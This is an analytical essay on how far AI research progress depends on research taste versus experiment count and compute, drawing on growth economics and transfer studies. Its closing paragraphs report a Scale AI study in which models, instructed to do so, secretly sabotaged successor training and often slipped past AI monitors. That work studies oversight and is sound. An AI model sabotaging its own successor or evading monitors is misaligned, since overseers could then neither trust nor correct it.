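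Jones showed how growth can continue under thin tails. Suppose that ideas are recipes, and that each recipe can include or leave out any of N ingredients. There are then 2^N possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, the quality of the best recipe grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes, and so in proportion to N. If researchers add ingredients at a constant percentage rate, productivity grows at that rate too. Under a normal distribution, it grows half as fast.

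For an AI laboratory, the ingredients could be optional changes to a training program. Twenty changes make about a million combinations, the best of which is 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. Forty make about a trillion, and the best is 7.1 above it. This calculation treats every combination as an independent draw, although two combinations that share 39 of their 40 choices will usually perform alike. Jones leaves such correlations to later research.

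The larger difficulty is that nobody can test a trillion training programs. Most combinations of ideas are terrible, and the economist George Akerlof is said to have given chicken ice cream as an example. Jones suggests that researchers can discard the bad ones almost instantly, as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. He also cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind.

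*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on these models, argues that progress under thin tails would slow down if testing every combination took real resources. By its calculation, someone who already has an idea five standard deviations above the mean must try more than 3 million others to find a better one. Even if research budgets grow exponentially, the number of attempts needed for steady growth rises faster. Jones's optimistic result therefore depends on people who can dismiss nearly all bad ideas without testing them, which is a large part of research taste.

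*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) also concluded that our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth more than the supply of ideas does. The essay illustrates this with 100 ideas that people combine in pairs. There are 4,950 pairs, and if 1% are useful, they yield 49 new ideas, which people can combine in turn. After a few rounds, the number of untested pairs jumps from 1.6 million to 153 million. If each test cost $1 million, the entire 2020 US economy could pay for only 21 million tests a year. Agents that propose ideas cheaply would reach this limit sooner, but would raise it only if they also made testing cheaper or chose better pairs.

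Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl doubt that AI can remove the limit permanently. Just 266 ideas can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe. No system could test every combination, but one with good judgement would not need to. Agrawal and his co-authors accept that AI could speed up innovation for a while in fields with too many combinations for people to handle but not too many for machines.

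### What better judgement is worth

If idea quality again follows a normal distribution and better taste raises the average idea by one standard deviation, the best of 100 attempts is 3.5 standard deviations above the old mean. Matching that without better taste would take about 2,600 attempts, so at this scale the improvement is equivalent to a 26-fold increase in experiments.

Better taste is worth even more to a laboratory that already runs many experiments. With it, 10,000 attempts match about 950,000 without it, or 95 times as many. This is because extra attempts have to find ideas further out in the tail of the distribution of idea quality, where ideas become rarer increasingly fast, while better taste shifts the whole distribution.

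More attempts can replace better ideas more easily when the distribution of idea quality has a heavy tail. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, doubling the quality of every idea improves the best one only as much as quadrupling the number of attempts, whether the laboratory starts with 100 or 10,000. But better taste might instead make exceptionally good ideas more common. If it lowered the exponent to 1.5, 100 attempts would match about 460 at the old exponent, and 10,000 would match about 215,000.

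Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI development and governance, gives a simpler account in which computing power and taste both multiply progress. Doubling computing power allows twice as many experiments, and doubling taste means researchers propose useful ones twice as often. His essay *You can't skip exploration* divides research into how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each one, and how well they choose them.

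If a laboratory only counts useful experiments, doubling its taste has the same effect as doubling its computing power, and each can fully replace the other. But in the lottery, the value of taste depends on how rare the desired idea is. Raising the mean by one standard deviation makes ideas above two standard deviations 7 times as common, and ideas above four standard deviations 43 times as common. Sourbut's multiplier is a good approximation for one kind of improvement at a time, but a multiplier measured on ordinary improvements would understate the value of taste in finding exceptional ones. At 100 attempts, for example, TasteVal's 2.3-fold result for Claude Opus 5.5 corresponds to a shift of only about 0.3 standard deviations.

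*You can't skip exploration* also compares two kinds of taste to a chef's ability to create good recipes and a food critic's ability to recognize them. A critic is especially useful when ideas take almost no effort to propose but a lot to test. If a critic's ratings have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the top-rated proposal is on average ρ times as far above the mean as the best one. With 100 proposals for every test and a correlation of 0.4, testing only the top-rated proposal raises the average quality of tested ideas by one standard deviation.

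A critic with a correlation of 0.4 would choose the better of two random proposals just 63% of the time. Judgement this poor can still replace a great many experiments, as long as it is equally good for unfamiliar ideas. A critic that prefers whatever resembles past successes would filter out the ideas that a laboratory most needs help finding. Asking for more proposals also has diminishing returns, since 10,000 proposals per test would raise the average by 1.5 standard deviations instead of 1.0.

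Taste can't replace experiments completely, because researchers acquire it by running experiments or watching others run them. Sourbut compares taste to capital that loses value as a field moves on, which happens quickly in AI. He argues that even the best reasoner would need experiments to make new discoveries. AI systems could have an advantage in acquiring taste, because every copy could learn from all the others' results, whereas people pass on only a small part of what they have learned.

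### Copies that think alike

So far, we have treated every attempt as independent. But copies of one model have the same training, so they will often suggest the same ideas. If 1,000 agents each choose at random from a list of 1,000 ideas, they will test only about 632 different ones. Ten thousand would cover the whole list, and further agents would add nothing.

Copies can also make the same mistake in different words. Suppose half the variance in the quality of their proposals comes from something they share, such as a wrong belief about what limits training. The best of 10,000 proposals is then 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 3.9. Fewer than 200 independent proposals would do as well. In the weak-to-strong study, agents drifted towards the same few approaches unless people assigned them different research directions. This suggests that the problem is real but that a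 laboratory can reduce it.

Growth models usually represent duplication with an exponent. In Jones's version, the number of ingredients that researchers have evaluated grows at the rate

dN/dt = α · R^λ · N^φ

where R is the number of researchers and α is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers get in one another's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and a negative φ means that the easy ones are running out. With a λ of 0.7, a hundred thousand researchers do the work of about 3,200 who never duplicate each other. With a λ of 0.4, they do the work of only 100.

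Jones and Williams (2000), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, included duplication in a model of the whole economy and found that the economy typically still invests too little in research, with exceptions that depend on the duplication effect. Adding researchers can therefore be worthwhile even when some of their effort is wasted. The duplication exponents describe human researchers, and it is unclear whether AI agents would duplicate more work or less. Copies of a model think more alike than people do, but they can also read a shared list of everything the others have tried.

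### Lucky winners

Noisy tests also make the winner look better than it is, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged about their agents' results. If the random error in each test is as large as the real variation among ideas, and both follow a normal distribution, the winner among 100 ideas will seem to be 3.5 standard deviations above the mean but will really be only 1.8 above it. The winner among 10,000 ideas will seem to be 5.4 above the mean but will really be 2.7 above it. The hundredfold increase in attempts still helps, but less than it did with perfect tests, and the exaggeration grows.

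Repeating tests is often a better use of the same budget than testing more ideas. If the laboratory tests 2,500 ideas four times each instead of 10,000 ideas once, the winner's true quality rises from 2.7 to 3.1. Better still, it can test many ideas once and retest only the promising ones, much as the stronger agents did in the optimizer competition.

Repeating a test averages out random errors, but not the error that arises when an idea exploits a flaw in the test, because the flaw is there every time. If errors from such flaws have a heavy tail and true quality has a thin one, an extremely high score is much more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extremely good idea. Beyond some point, more attempts would then make the chosen idea worse on average, even as its score kept rising.

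### Steps that have to wait

Some ideas occur to people only after earlier ones have succeeded. Nobody could have tuned Muon's coefficients before somebody proposed Muon. Jones makes a similar point about smartphones, which depended on the earlier inventions of telephones and semiconductors.

Suppose an advance needs five steps, each of which can be found only after the previous one has worked. Each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the next step, and a test takes a day. With 10 attempts a day, the advance takes about 500 days on average. With 1,000 a day, it takes about 8. With 100,000 a day, it still takes 5, because the five steps must be tested one after another. More attempts help a great deal until each step takes about one round of testing, but very little after that. To go faster, a laboratory would have to shorten the tests or find an idea that skips a step.

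Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* models a ceiling on how well research inputs can work in parallel. New technology can raise this ceiling. As long as it rises as fast as the inputs grow, it does not change the usual conclusions about self-improvement.

Working in sequence also has a large benefit, which the lottery leaves out. In an evolutionary search like AutoML-Zero, later attempts build on earlier successes. Suppose each round starts from the previous winner, and the standard deviation of possible changes shrinks by 10% every round as the easy improvements run out. A single round of 10,000 attempts gains 3.9 of the original standard deviations. Splitting the same 10,000 attempts into ten rounds of 1,000 gains about 21, and splitting them into a hundred rounds of 100 gains about 25.

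The best argument for trial and error in this model is that a search without any originality can get far beyond what one huge batch of guesses would find, provided that each small step scores better than the last. But a search of a hundred rounds takes a hundred times as long as a single round, so a laboratory can't get most of this benefit just by adding agents.

### Which distribution does AI research resemble?

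Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the share of ideas above a threshold falls to a quarter whenever the threshold doubles. Under a normal distribution, each doubling reduces the share by a larger factor. Moving the threshold from one standard deviation above the mean to two divides the share by about 7, and moving it from two to four divides it by about 720. One way to find out which distribution fits better is to keep a complete record of attempts, including the failures, and measure them all against the same starting point.

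Telling a lognormal distribution from a Pareto distribution takes a lot of data. In the table of distributions, their results are nearly the same for 100 draws (11.7 and 12.0), but differ almost threefold for 10,000. DeepScientist's 21 improvements, spread over three unrelated problems, are far too few to distinguish them.

Jones also used patents as a test. If new inventions are constant percentage improvements, as in Kortum's model, a constant number each year is enough for steady growth. If tails are thin, each invention is a smaller percentage improvement than the last, so steady growth needs more and more of them. American inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model, but they received 186,000 in 2019. Breakthrough patents, which other researchers had identified by comparing each patent's text with those of earlier and later patents,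 also increased more than 20-fold over the twentieth century.

Jones calculates that, under Kortum's model, the rise in patents should have made economic growth eight times faster. It did not, and he concludes that the evidence favours thin tails and combinations. He admits that none of the measures is very good. Changes in the law may have made patents easier to get, and the number of breakthroughs fell sharply during the Second World War and then stayed fairly flat for decades.

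The scattered figures from AI suggest that the distribution of gains has a heavier tail. The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and Amodei's account both include many small gains and very few large ones, but neither gives the number of failed attempts behind each success. The transformer would also have looked much less exceptional in a smaller test.

Even if the whole field's ideas have a heavy tail, an agent's ideas may not, because an agent that only varies known recipes draws from a narrower distribution.

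Laboratories could test how far more attempts can replace better ideas by giving the same open problem to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents working independently. They would retest each group's best result on fresh data and repeat the exercise often enough to average out luck. If the quality of results followed a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the best result would improve about 3.2-fold with every tenfold increase in agents. If the best result barely improved between 100 and 1,000 agents, the laboratory would probably do better to spend its money on better proposals than on more agents.

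## Do cheap small experiments show what works at full scale?

The number of ideas a laboratory can test depends on how much compute each test needs. With a budget of 10^26 FLOP, it can run a million tests at 10^20 FLOP each, or a hundred at 10^24, roughly the size of the large run in the rescaling example. Under the normal distribution in the lottery model, the best of a million ideas is 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a hundred is 2.5 above it.

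A small test can be useful even if it is only moderately accurate. By the same rule as for a critic's ratings, the million small tests beat the hundred large ones if their scores correlate with an idea's value at full scale at above about 0.5 (2.5/4.9). If the correlation is much lower, the laboratory has to rely mainly on the hundred large tests, so it depends far more on choosing the right ideas for them.

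A single correlation can hide differences between kinds of improvement, though. Small tests might rank ordinary refinements well but miss the scale-dependent improvements, which Gundlach and colleagues credited with most of the gains they traced.

### Which advances show up at small scale?

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) argued that small tests miss the biggest advances. He and his colleagues called an advance compute-independent if it helps at both small and large scales, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even hurts, until a model uses a lot of computing power. Josephson concluded that laboratories had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important advances. He credited compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99% of the total gain.

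The estimates behind the essay are in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). Some come from earlier papers, and others from training two small language models.

| Advance | Class | Gain estimated from earlier papers | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20- to 50-fold | | |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7- to 11-fold | | |
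| Sparse attention (each word attends to only some earlier words) | Dependent | 4.8- to 7-fold | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (sets of attention weights share keys and values) | Dependent | None in training | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to represent word order) | Independent | 1.7-fold | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67-fold | 1.84 | 1.42 |

Josephson doesn't explain how he got 99%. Based on the estimates from earlier papers, the compute-dependent advances account for about 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. That matches the share Gundlach and colleagues found, but the two lists contain different advances.

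The classification is a bigger problem than the percentage. Sanderson and colleagues classify an advance by where its largest benefits appear, and they allow that researchers may first notice it in a small experiment. But a search can find an advance if a small test shows any benefit at all. The 20-fold estimate for the transformer comes from comparing its base model, which took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, with an earlier translation system that took 7.7 × 10^19. So the evidence for the largest compute-dependent advance came from a small training run. A reader of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* on LessWrong similarly objected that researchers first developed the three largest advances at tiny scale.

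Multi-query attention saves memory when a model is producing text, and in the original 2019 tests it cut the time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. A researcher who timed the model would have seen this 12-fold speedup immediately, even though the training loss showed no benefit.

The new experiments don't answer the question either. The two models differ in size by only about a factor of two, which is too little to establish a trend. Rotary embeddings and layer normalization, whose benefits supposedly don't depend on scale, lost much of their advantage in the larger model. The gains also look inconsistent. Each gain compares how many steps a method and the baseline need to reach the same loss, normally the baseline's final loss. In the larger model, sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), so its gain should be above 1, not 0.96.

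Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few laboratories can run experiments at the largest scale. Josephson replies that leading laboratories now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of top chips. Both could be right if the useful tests are far smaller than a full run but still too expensive for most researchers.

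Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations in two openly released models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation the experiments in each original paper used. About half of the innovations took no more computation than training GPT-2. All the experiments in the transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so 10^26 FLOP would be enough for 2.5 million projects of that size. Nine innovations took almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which a short run can verify.

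These totals leave out failed experiments, and often the later work of confirming that an idea helps large models. The totals have also grown about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that the typical innovation, excluding those that need almost no compute, would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. The budget would then be enough for only a hundred of them. But some of the growth may reflect researchers using the extra chips they had, in which case future innovations might not need that much compute.

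### Do published improvements transfer?

Even a clear gain in one small experiment can disappear in another. When Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google re-tested published changes to the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, most of the gains disappeared. The Evolved Transformer, for instance, scored 26.58 on English-to-German translation, against 26.62 for the ordinary transformer.

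Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 of the changes to check whether they had been implemented correctly. All six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. The researchers also tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, to see whether better settings would help. Only two did better than the researchers' first attempt, and neither matched the ordinary transformer. The researchers concluded that changes to the transformer often don't transfer between codebases and tasks.

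This is weaker evidence against small experiments than it may seem. The re-tests showed that gains can vanish in somebody else's code, but they used models of about 223 million parameters, so they didn't show that gains vanish in much larger models. A laboratory can avoid much of the problem of switching code by testing every idea in the code it will use for its large run.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes. For each change, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which takes about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, close to the small tests in the budget above. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. Scores from repeat runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Twelve changes moved the score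 by more than twice that amount, six up and six down, and the other seven had no clear effect.

With 19 comparisons, there is a 62% chance of at least one false positive even if none of the changes work. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues were left with two improvements. They then tried 12 of the changes on a model with 3 billion parameters. The seven promising changes that trained successfully all helped again, and two that had clearly failed before failed again. But HybridNorm, one of the two improvements that had survived the correction, made training break down in all three attempts.

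The ranking also changed, and the best method at 3 billion parameters had been seventh at 1.2 billion. On this evidence, a small test can show which changes help, but not which will help most. However, the larger runs took only about 2.5 times as much computation, while going from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP is a 10,000-fold increase. The researchers also kept all other settings fixed, so a laboratory might have got HybridNorm to work by adjusting them.

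Loss was a risky measure for some changes. One alternative form of attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. A search that accepted any faster variant with nearly the same loss could have kept it.

### Reading a trend from several sizes

Researchers can learn more by testing an idea at several sizes. They train one series of models with the change and another without it, giving each model perhaps ten times the computing power of the one before. They then fit a scaling law to each series and extend the two curves to the size of the planned run.

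The comparison is fair only if each model's settings suit its size. In a wider layer, each output sums more inputs, so the same adjustment to every parameter moves the output further. A step size that works for a small model may therefore be too big for a large one. With the Adam optimizer, researchers can largely correct for this by dividing the step size for the inner matrices by the layer's width. They can then choose settings on a small model and use them on a larger one. The overlong warm-up in Kaplan's short runs shows how unsuitable settings can distort a comparison.

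Suppose the old method follows the scaling law from the rescaling example, with a limit of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.05. A new method starts out worse but has an exponent of 0.06, so its loss falls faster.

| Computing power (small test = 1) | Loss with old method | Loss with new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.300 | 3.400 |
| 10 | 3.126 | 3.181 |
| 100 | 2.971 | 2.990 |
| 1,000 | 2.833 | 2.823 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.502 | 2.442 |

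A search that used only the smallest test would discard the new method. The new method overtakes the old one at about 430 times that size, and in the large run the old method would need 4.7 times as much computing power to match it. The gap already shrinks from 0.100 to 0.055 to 0.019 in the first three rows. The six tests in those rows together take about 1/4,500 of the computing power of the large run.

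Small errors grow when researchers extend the curves this far. If random variation in each loss has a standard deviation of 0.005, the first three rows would give a 95% interval of roughly 2- to 9-fold for the new method's gain in the large run, which is still enough to justify a bigger test. Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's steeper curve with models of under 30 million parameters. This suggests that researchers could have seen the most important crossing of the past decade early if they had known which design to test.

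A method can also help at small scale but hurt at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research which found that filtering training data helped when computing power was limited, but that with enough computing power it was best not to filter at all. Here too, a series of experiments at increasing scales would show the advantage shrinking.

Some effects of scale don't appear as a trend in small experiments. A series of small models too weak to earn rewards in reinforcement learning might show no progress at any size tested. HybridNorm looked good until the network became deep enough for training to fail. In such cases, researchers need a theory of what the small models lack or what might break in the large ones.

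### Progress without more computing power

Forethought uses an early version of the figures from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much past algorithmic progress depended on laboratories buying more chips. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in computing power, but it would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the 155-fold gain would have come from the switch to the transformer.

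The effect could be even larger, because Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought cites two studies with higher estimates, one of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. Their estimates differ greatly, but in both studies the gain grows with computing power.

Forethought accepts that progress might slow sharply if computing power stopped growing, but it also gives an argument for the opposite. If each scale makes a different set of ideas useful, progress at 10^18 FLOP is a poor guide to what researchers could find at 10^27, or one day at 10^32. A laboratory that stopped buying chips after reaching a new scale might still have many untried ideas that work there. This argument is a good reason to be less certain about the future, but little reason to expect many such ideas.

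More computing power could also reduce the need for taste. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. A researcher who tried a badly built version at today's scale might find it 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and would still notice the improvement. Someone would have to think of the transformer first, but testing it at that scale would make them much less likely to reject it by mistake.

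### Can research labour replace computing power?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it for AI research. They assumed that research effort has the form

F(K, L) = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is computing power for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. If σ is above 1, adding labour can increase research effort without limit, even with the same chips. If it is below 1, there is a ceiling. With equal weights and equal starting amounts, unlimited labour would multiply effort by at most 32 if σ were 0.83, and by at most 2 if it were 0.5. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a ceiling of about 30 for the first case.

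A firm that wants to keep its costs down will use more of whichever input gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu show that the formula then implies

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of computing power. They fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got a σ of 2.58. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms had used far more of it per employee. In this version, labour and computing power are good substitutes.

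In their second version, the input is the number of experiments a firm can run near the size of its largest models:

E = x · (research computing power / training computing power)

The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If tests at a thousandth of full size are accurate, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra labour would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

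The two results differ because a unit of computation got cheaper while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet firms did not switch from experiments to labour.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of training computing power at every firm in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Training computing power then appears on both sides of the second equation, and the estimate of σ depends only on how the number of employees varied with prices at a given level of training computing power. The first estimate is fragile too. It fell to 0.89, which would imply a ceiling, when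 they calculated the price of computing power differently.

The ratio of labour to computing power has changed enormously without a shortage of either stopping progress, which is some evidence against a low ceiling. But a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* concedes that this argument is weaker if progress depends on experiments near the largest scale. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers, which would measure the effect of computing power much more directly than wages and chip prices can.

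### Getting more from a fixed budget

Whitfill and Wu also describe how more careful selection and design of experiments might let labour replace computing power. Their second version keeps x constant, which rules out some of this substitution. For example, if better researchers could extrapolate accurately from tests at a ten-thousandth of full size instead of a thousandth, the same chips would allow ten times as many useful experiments.

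A laboratory can also combine small and large tests. Suppose small-test results have a correlation of 0.5 with full-scale value. If the laboratory uses its 10^26 FLOP on small tests alone or large tests alone, the best idea it finds is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If it uses half the compute for 500,000 small tests and the other half for large tests of the top 50 ideas, the best idea is about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Even with a correlation of 0.2, the combination reaches 3.0 standard deviations.

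This kind of screening would still reject the method with the crossing curve. To find such methods, the laboratory has to save some larger tests for ideas that score badly but improve quickly with size, or for ideas that someone has a good theoretical reason to believe in. Choosing ideas on theoretical grounds requires judgement that a blind search lacks.

Testing several changes at once can save more runs. In a balanced set of eight runs, researchers can switch each of seven changes on in four runs and off in the other four. Comparing the two averages for each change is as precise as running the baseline four times and each change four times separately, which would take 32 runs. But this saving depends on the changes not affecting one another, and Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements often overlap. Researchers need extra runs to detect such overlap.

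Agents that design experiments also need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing power for experiments, for running AI systems and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. In a lab with a fixed number of chips, an extra hour of agent planning is worthwhile only if it saves more computation than it uses.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that the best models can already make such savings on small tasks. But every score measured work at that small scale, so the models never had to predict the results of a run 10,000 times larger.

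## What would each answer mean for the speed of automation?

How quickly AI systems could take over AI research depends on whether continued progress requires new concepts or only small, tested improvements, and on whether AI systems can supply new concepts. These two questions give four cases.

| Case | What agents do | What people still do | Bottleneck | First distinctive sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
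| Search is enough, AI can't supply new concepts | Nearly all research | Set goals and build reliable scores | Computing power and evaluators | Fast gains that don't run out |
| Search is enough, AI can supply new concepts | All research | Set goals and check results | Computing power and checking | Fewer experiments per improvement |
| New concepts needed, AI can't supply them | Refinement of existing frameworks | Invent new frameworks | Human ideas | Fast gains that shrink |
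| New concepts needed, AI can supply them | All research | Set goals and check results | Large tests of unfamiliar ideas | A laboratory adopts a framework that an agent proposed |

As a rough illustration, suppose it takes eight years to refine a framework until little is left to gain, and two more to find and establish the next one. Agents that refine ten times faster would cut the eight years to about ten months. If search is enough, progress becomes ten times faster. If people must still find each new framework at the old pace, a full cycle takes 2.8 years instead of ten, so progress is only 3.6 times faster. Even instant refinement would make it only five times faster. If agents refined ten times faster and AI also halved the time needed to find and establish a framework, progress would be 5.6 times faster.

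Progress would look the same in all of these calculations for the first ten months. A laboratory whose methods suddenly began improving ten times faster could not tell from the speed alone whether that pace would last. The calculations assume that the laboratory can run ten times as many useful experiments.

### If search is enough

Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 455* that AI could automate its own development without having radical new ideas. He describes researchers taking a system that works, training it with more data and computing power, fixing what breaks and scaling up again. Occasionally an idea such as the transformer or mixture of experts changes the field, but most of the work is "meat and potatoes" engineering. Clark thinks AI can already automate much of this engineering, and perhaps all of it. Even uncreative systems could then improve themselves, though more slowly than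 creative ones.

He supports this with results from many tests. In one, an agent reproduces a paper's results from its code, and the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another, Anthropic asks its models to make a small language model train faster on ordinary processors. The average speedup rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Agents did less well at post-training small models. The best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions the models' developers released.

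These tests all have clear scores, so they are better evidence about engineering than about research as a whole. Clark's argument also relies on how researchers spend their time, but a small share of the work can produce a large share of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 72% of the gains they traced to the transformer alone, though only eight people wrote the paper that introduced it.

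Clark estimated about a 60% chance that a frontier model could train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance for 2027. The 2027 figure is lower because he thinks research requires some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. For example, mathematicians used a Google model on about 700 of Erdős's problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. His 60% estimate therefore seems to depend partly on AI becoming more creative, even though most of his evidence concerns engineering.

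If automation hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, a fundamental deficiency in the current technology will be more likely, but not certain. Clark goes too far in writing that the delay will have revealed such a deficiency, one that only human invention can fix. Suppose there was a 25% chance of this deficiency from the start, and that it would certainly prevent automation by that date. For the overall chance of automation to be 60%, the chance without a deficiency must be 80%. If automation then didn't arrive in time, the probability of a deficiency would rise from 25% to about 63%. The remaining probability would be for other explanations, such as a shortage of chips or a decision to slow down.

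If search is enough, the speedup depends heavily on how well agents work in parallel. Clark's newsletter summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of swarms, which are groups of agents that work together on one task. A swarm of four needed about twice as many total tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance, but could in theory finish in half the time. Making a swarm ten times larger improved performance only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens.

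That corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7 in Jones's formula for duplicated research effort, and Ord thinks swarms resemble human teams in this respect. If the pattern held for swarms far larger than those he studied, then even at the lower value, a hundred thousand agents would accomplish as much as a few hundred that never duplicated each other's work. Ord had hoped for a lower λ because it would have made runaway self-improvement less likely.

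AI systems might also be able to produce new concepts even if automating research doesn't strictly require them. Those concepts would then reduce the number of experiments needed. A single new design could match what refinement would achieve only after thousands of tests, which would matter most to a laboratory with few chips. Outsiders would find the difference hard to see because progress would already be fast, but researchers in the laboratory would notice that the agents needed fewer tests for each improvement.

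### If people have to supply the concepts

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. One scenario in the paper uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to take up most of the time. In this scenario, AI writes code and runs experiments but can't come up with new research programmes, so people remain closely involved and progress stays manageable. The fivefold limit in the rough calculation follows from the same rule.

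In interviews about their work for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), researchers considered engineering easier to automate than generating ideas.

But people who invent concepts also have to test them, and agents can help. Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that laboratories can gain a great deal by shortening the time between a researcher's idea and its result. Agents could turn loose instructions into code, restart failed runs, look for bugs and flag strange data. Laboratories already know how to train models for these tasks, because they can score the outcome or record their own researchers doing the work.

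If Paleka is right, the two years allowed for finding a framework could shrink even if no agent had an original idea. Cutting that time to one year would give the same 5.6-fold speedup as agents that could do half the inventing. The poor grades in the shadow evaluations are therefore weak evidence about how much the same agents would speed up a good researcher.

Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make. Progress might then be very fast while people remained central to it. If a laboratory laid off junior engineers and recruited research scientists, that could be an early clue that it expects to automate engineering first and to keep depending on human ideas.

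### If AI can supply them

Once AI systems can also supply the conceptual insights, research can continue without people. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the hypothesis that such systems would start runaway recursive self-improvement.

Full automation doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate. Each doubling of AI's efficiency speeds up research, but the next doubling takes more work because the easier ideas have already been found. Suppose the first doubling takes eight months and each one needs 1.5 times as much work as the last. If every doubling also makes research twice as fast, the second takes six months and the third 4.5. In this model, infinitely many doublings would fit into 32 months, so some physical limit would have to end the process. If every doubling makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the first three take 8,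 9.2 and 10.7 months. Progress then slows even though AI does all the work. Toner and colleagues call the two outcomes "explosion" and "fizzle". Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that AI's feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives research taste a central role in its model of AI progress. In the model, automating coding lets a laboratory run experiments faster, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The model's next major step after automated coding is a system whose taste matches that of the best human researchers. If taste then improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips.

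Clark asks whether AI can be creative at all, whereas the AI Futures Project asks how fast AI's research taste improves, which is easier to model mathematically. But if inventing a framework and choosing good experiments within one are separate abilities, a model that represents both with a single quantity for taste could predict automation sooner than it will happen.

People would still have to check what these systems build, and small faults could add up. Clark gives the example of a 99.9% accurate method for keeping AI systems to their intended goals. If each generation trains the next and the errors compound, accuracy falls to 95% after 50 generations and to about 61% after 500. Real errors may not compound this steadily, since people can correct some of them along the way.

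But errors have to be noticed before they can be corrected. Scale AI gave models a normal task in training a successor, along with a harmful side task to carry out secretly. Clark reports that the models achieved the side task in 180 of 374 runs, or 48%. AI monitors that read the transcripts ranked the attacks well but missed many of them when the threshold for raising an alarm was strict. Scale AI had told the models to attempt sabotage, so the result shows that they are capable of it but not whether they would choose to do it. Even so, a laboratory might have to slow its research to the speed at which it could check the results.

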